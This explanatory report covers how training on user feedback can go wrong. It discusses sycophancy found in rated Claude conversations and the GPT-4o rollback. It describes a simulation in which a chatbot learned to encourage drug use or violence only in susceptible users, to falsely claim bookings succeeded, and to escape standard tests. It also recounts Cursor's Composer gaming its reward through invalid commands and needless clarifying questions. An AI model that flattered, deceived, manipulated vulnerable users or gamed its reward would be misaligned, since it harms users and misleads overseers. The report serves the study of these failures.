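In a study of 13 people aged 36 to 70, participants readily used the thumbs buttons for unhelpful answers. But when a problem was serious, such as a harmful answer, some ignored the buttons and looked for a way to report it or contact customer support. They also disagreed about whether a thumb rated the latest answer or the whole feature. A reward model trained on thumbs could miss some of the worst outputs and attach other complaints to the wrong answer. The study can suggest whose feedback is missing from the data, but its sample is too small and too narrow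 in age to measure how much is missing.

A thumbs-up can also reward something that harms the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. It used a classifier to find conversations in which the assistant might be confirming false beliefs, making moral judgements on the user's behalf or scripting personal decisions. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

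Ratings were well below average when users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then said they regretted it, but above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users marked down harm they had noticed, and thumbs ratings can capture little harm beyond that.

This does not prove that users preferred the harmful replies, because nobody showed them an alternative, and each rating covered a whole conversation. The same paper tested an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. When it chose the best of up to 32 replies to artificial prompts, such behaviour stayed about as common. Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may therefore carry more of this risk than a reward model trained on broader preferences.

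### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to a failure in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

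The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the rise in sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A small change in the reward weights can be enough to make a flattering reply outscore an honest one. Suppose the main signal scores the honest reply 0.6 higher, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 1.0 higher. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, the honest reply leads by 0.28. With 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.04, and reinforcement learning can turn a small lead into a large change in behaviour. OpenAI has not published the reward weights it used.

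OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its automatic tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test, in which users seemed to like it. That test was partly based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a bias with the new reward signal and was not an independent check on it.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI later said that it would test for sycophancy before each release and that behaviour problems could block a launch even when A/B results were good. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much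 that signal contributed to the sycophancy.

Meta's version 12 failed in a way that users disliked, so a one-week test of their behaviour was enough to reveal the problem. Many users initially liked what the GPT-4o update did, and the same kind of test gave favourable results.

### When only a few users reward harm

An average can hide a problem that affects few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) simulated a chatbot that trains repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. They started with Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained model, and used other language models as the users. After each round, they trained the chatbot with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs.

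When every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour, the chatbot picked it up within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged drug use or violence if the user wanted to hear that. In another setting, where a booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

The team then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, so that only they gave high ratings to encouragement of harmful wishes. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. The trained chatbot encouraged harm in the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could earn the best ratings from both groups because it could tell them apart, so ratings from the 98% who wanted good advice did not protect the rest.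 The result did not depend on descriptions that called users gullible.

Such behaviour is hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible user, and otherwise would probably see only two or three.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data, even up to 75% of the training mixture, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of travelling, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

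Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users and wrote the instructions that made them reward harm. Their experiment shows that training can find a small group of such users if one exists, but not how large that group is among real users or how consistently its members would reward harmful answers. The ratings of Claude conversations make it plausible that some people would reward such answers, at least when they involve flattery or false beliefs.

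### Coding tools that retrain within hours

Some coding tools learn from what users do with an output, which can be more informative than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. The code editor Cursor has a Tab feature that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a loop that uses the programmer's choice to accept or not directly as the reward, so it avoids the problem of a weak learned reward model.

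In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its reward by making a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. In actual use, the reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on what the model can suggest next.

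The team releases an updated model, collects reactions to it and starts the next training step within two hours, so nearly all the data come from the current version. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). The gain came mostly from dropping suggestions that people did not want, which is useful but doesn't show that the model got better at writing code.

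In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a similar loop at Cursor for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the model, tests it for regressions and can release a new version about every five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error.

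Fast updates did not prevent reward hacking. At first, the team discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model was never penalized for them. It began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad outcomes. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The rate of edits fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

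The choice of reward signal can change how often a model asks clarifying questions. Meta found that rewarding predicted thumbs ratings discouraged them, and that training on heart reactions halved the number of follow-up questions. Cursor's reward encouraged too many clarifying questions. Each reward counted questions differently, which could explain the different results even if both products' users agreed on what makes a good question.

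Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. This is an advantage over a simulation, but only if the objections affect the reward, and with the broken commands they did not. Users also have to notice the fault. The loop will count an edit that stays in someone's code for months as a success, even if it contains a security hole that nobody has found.
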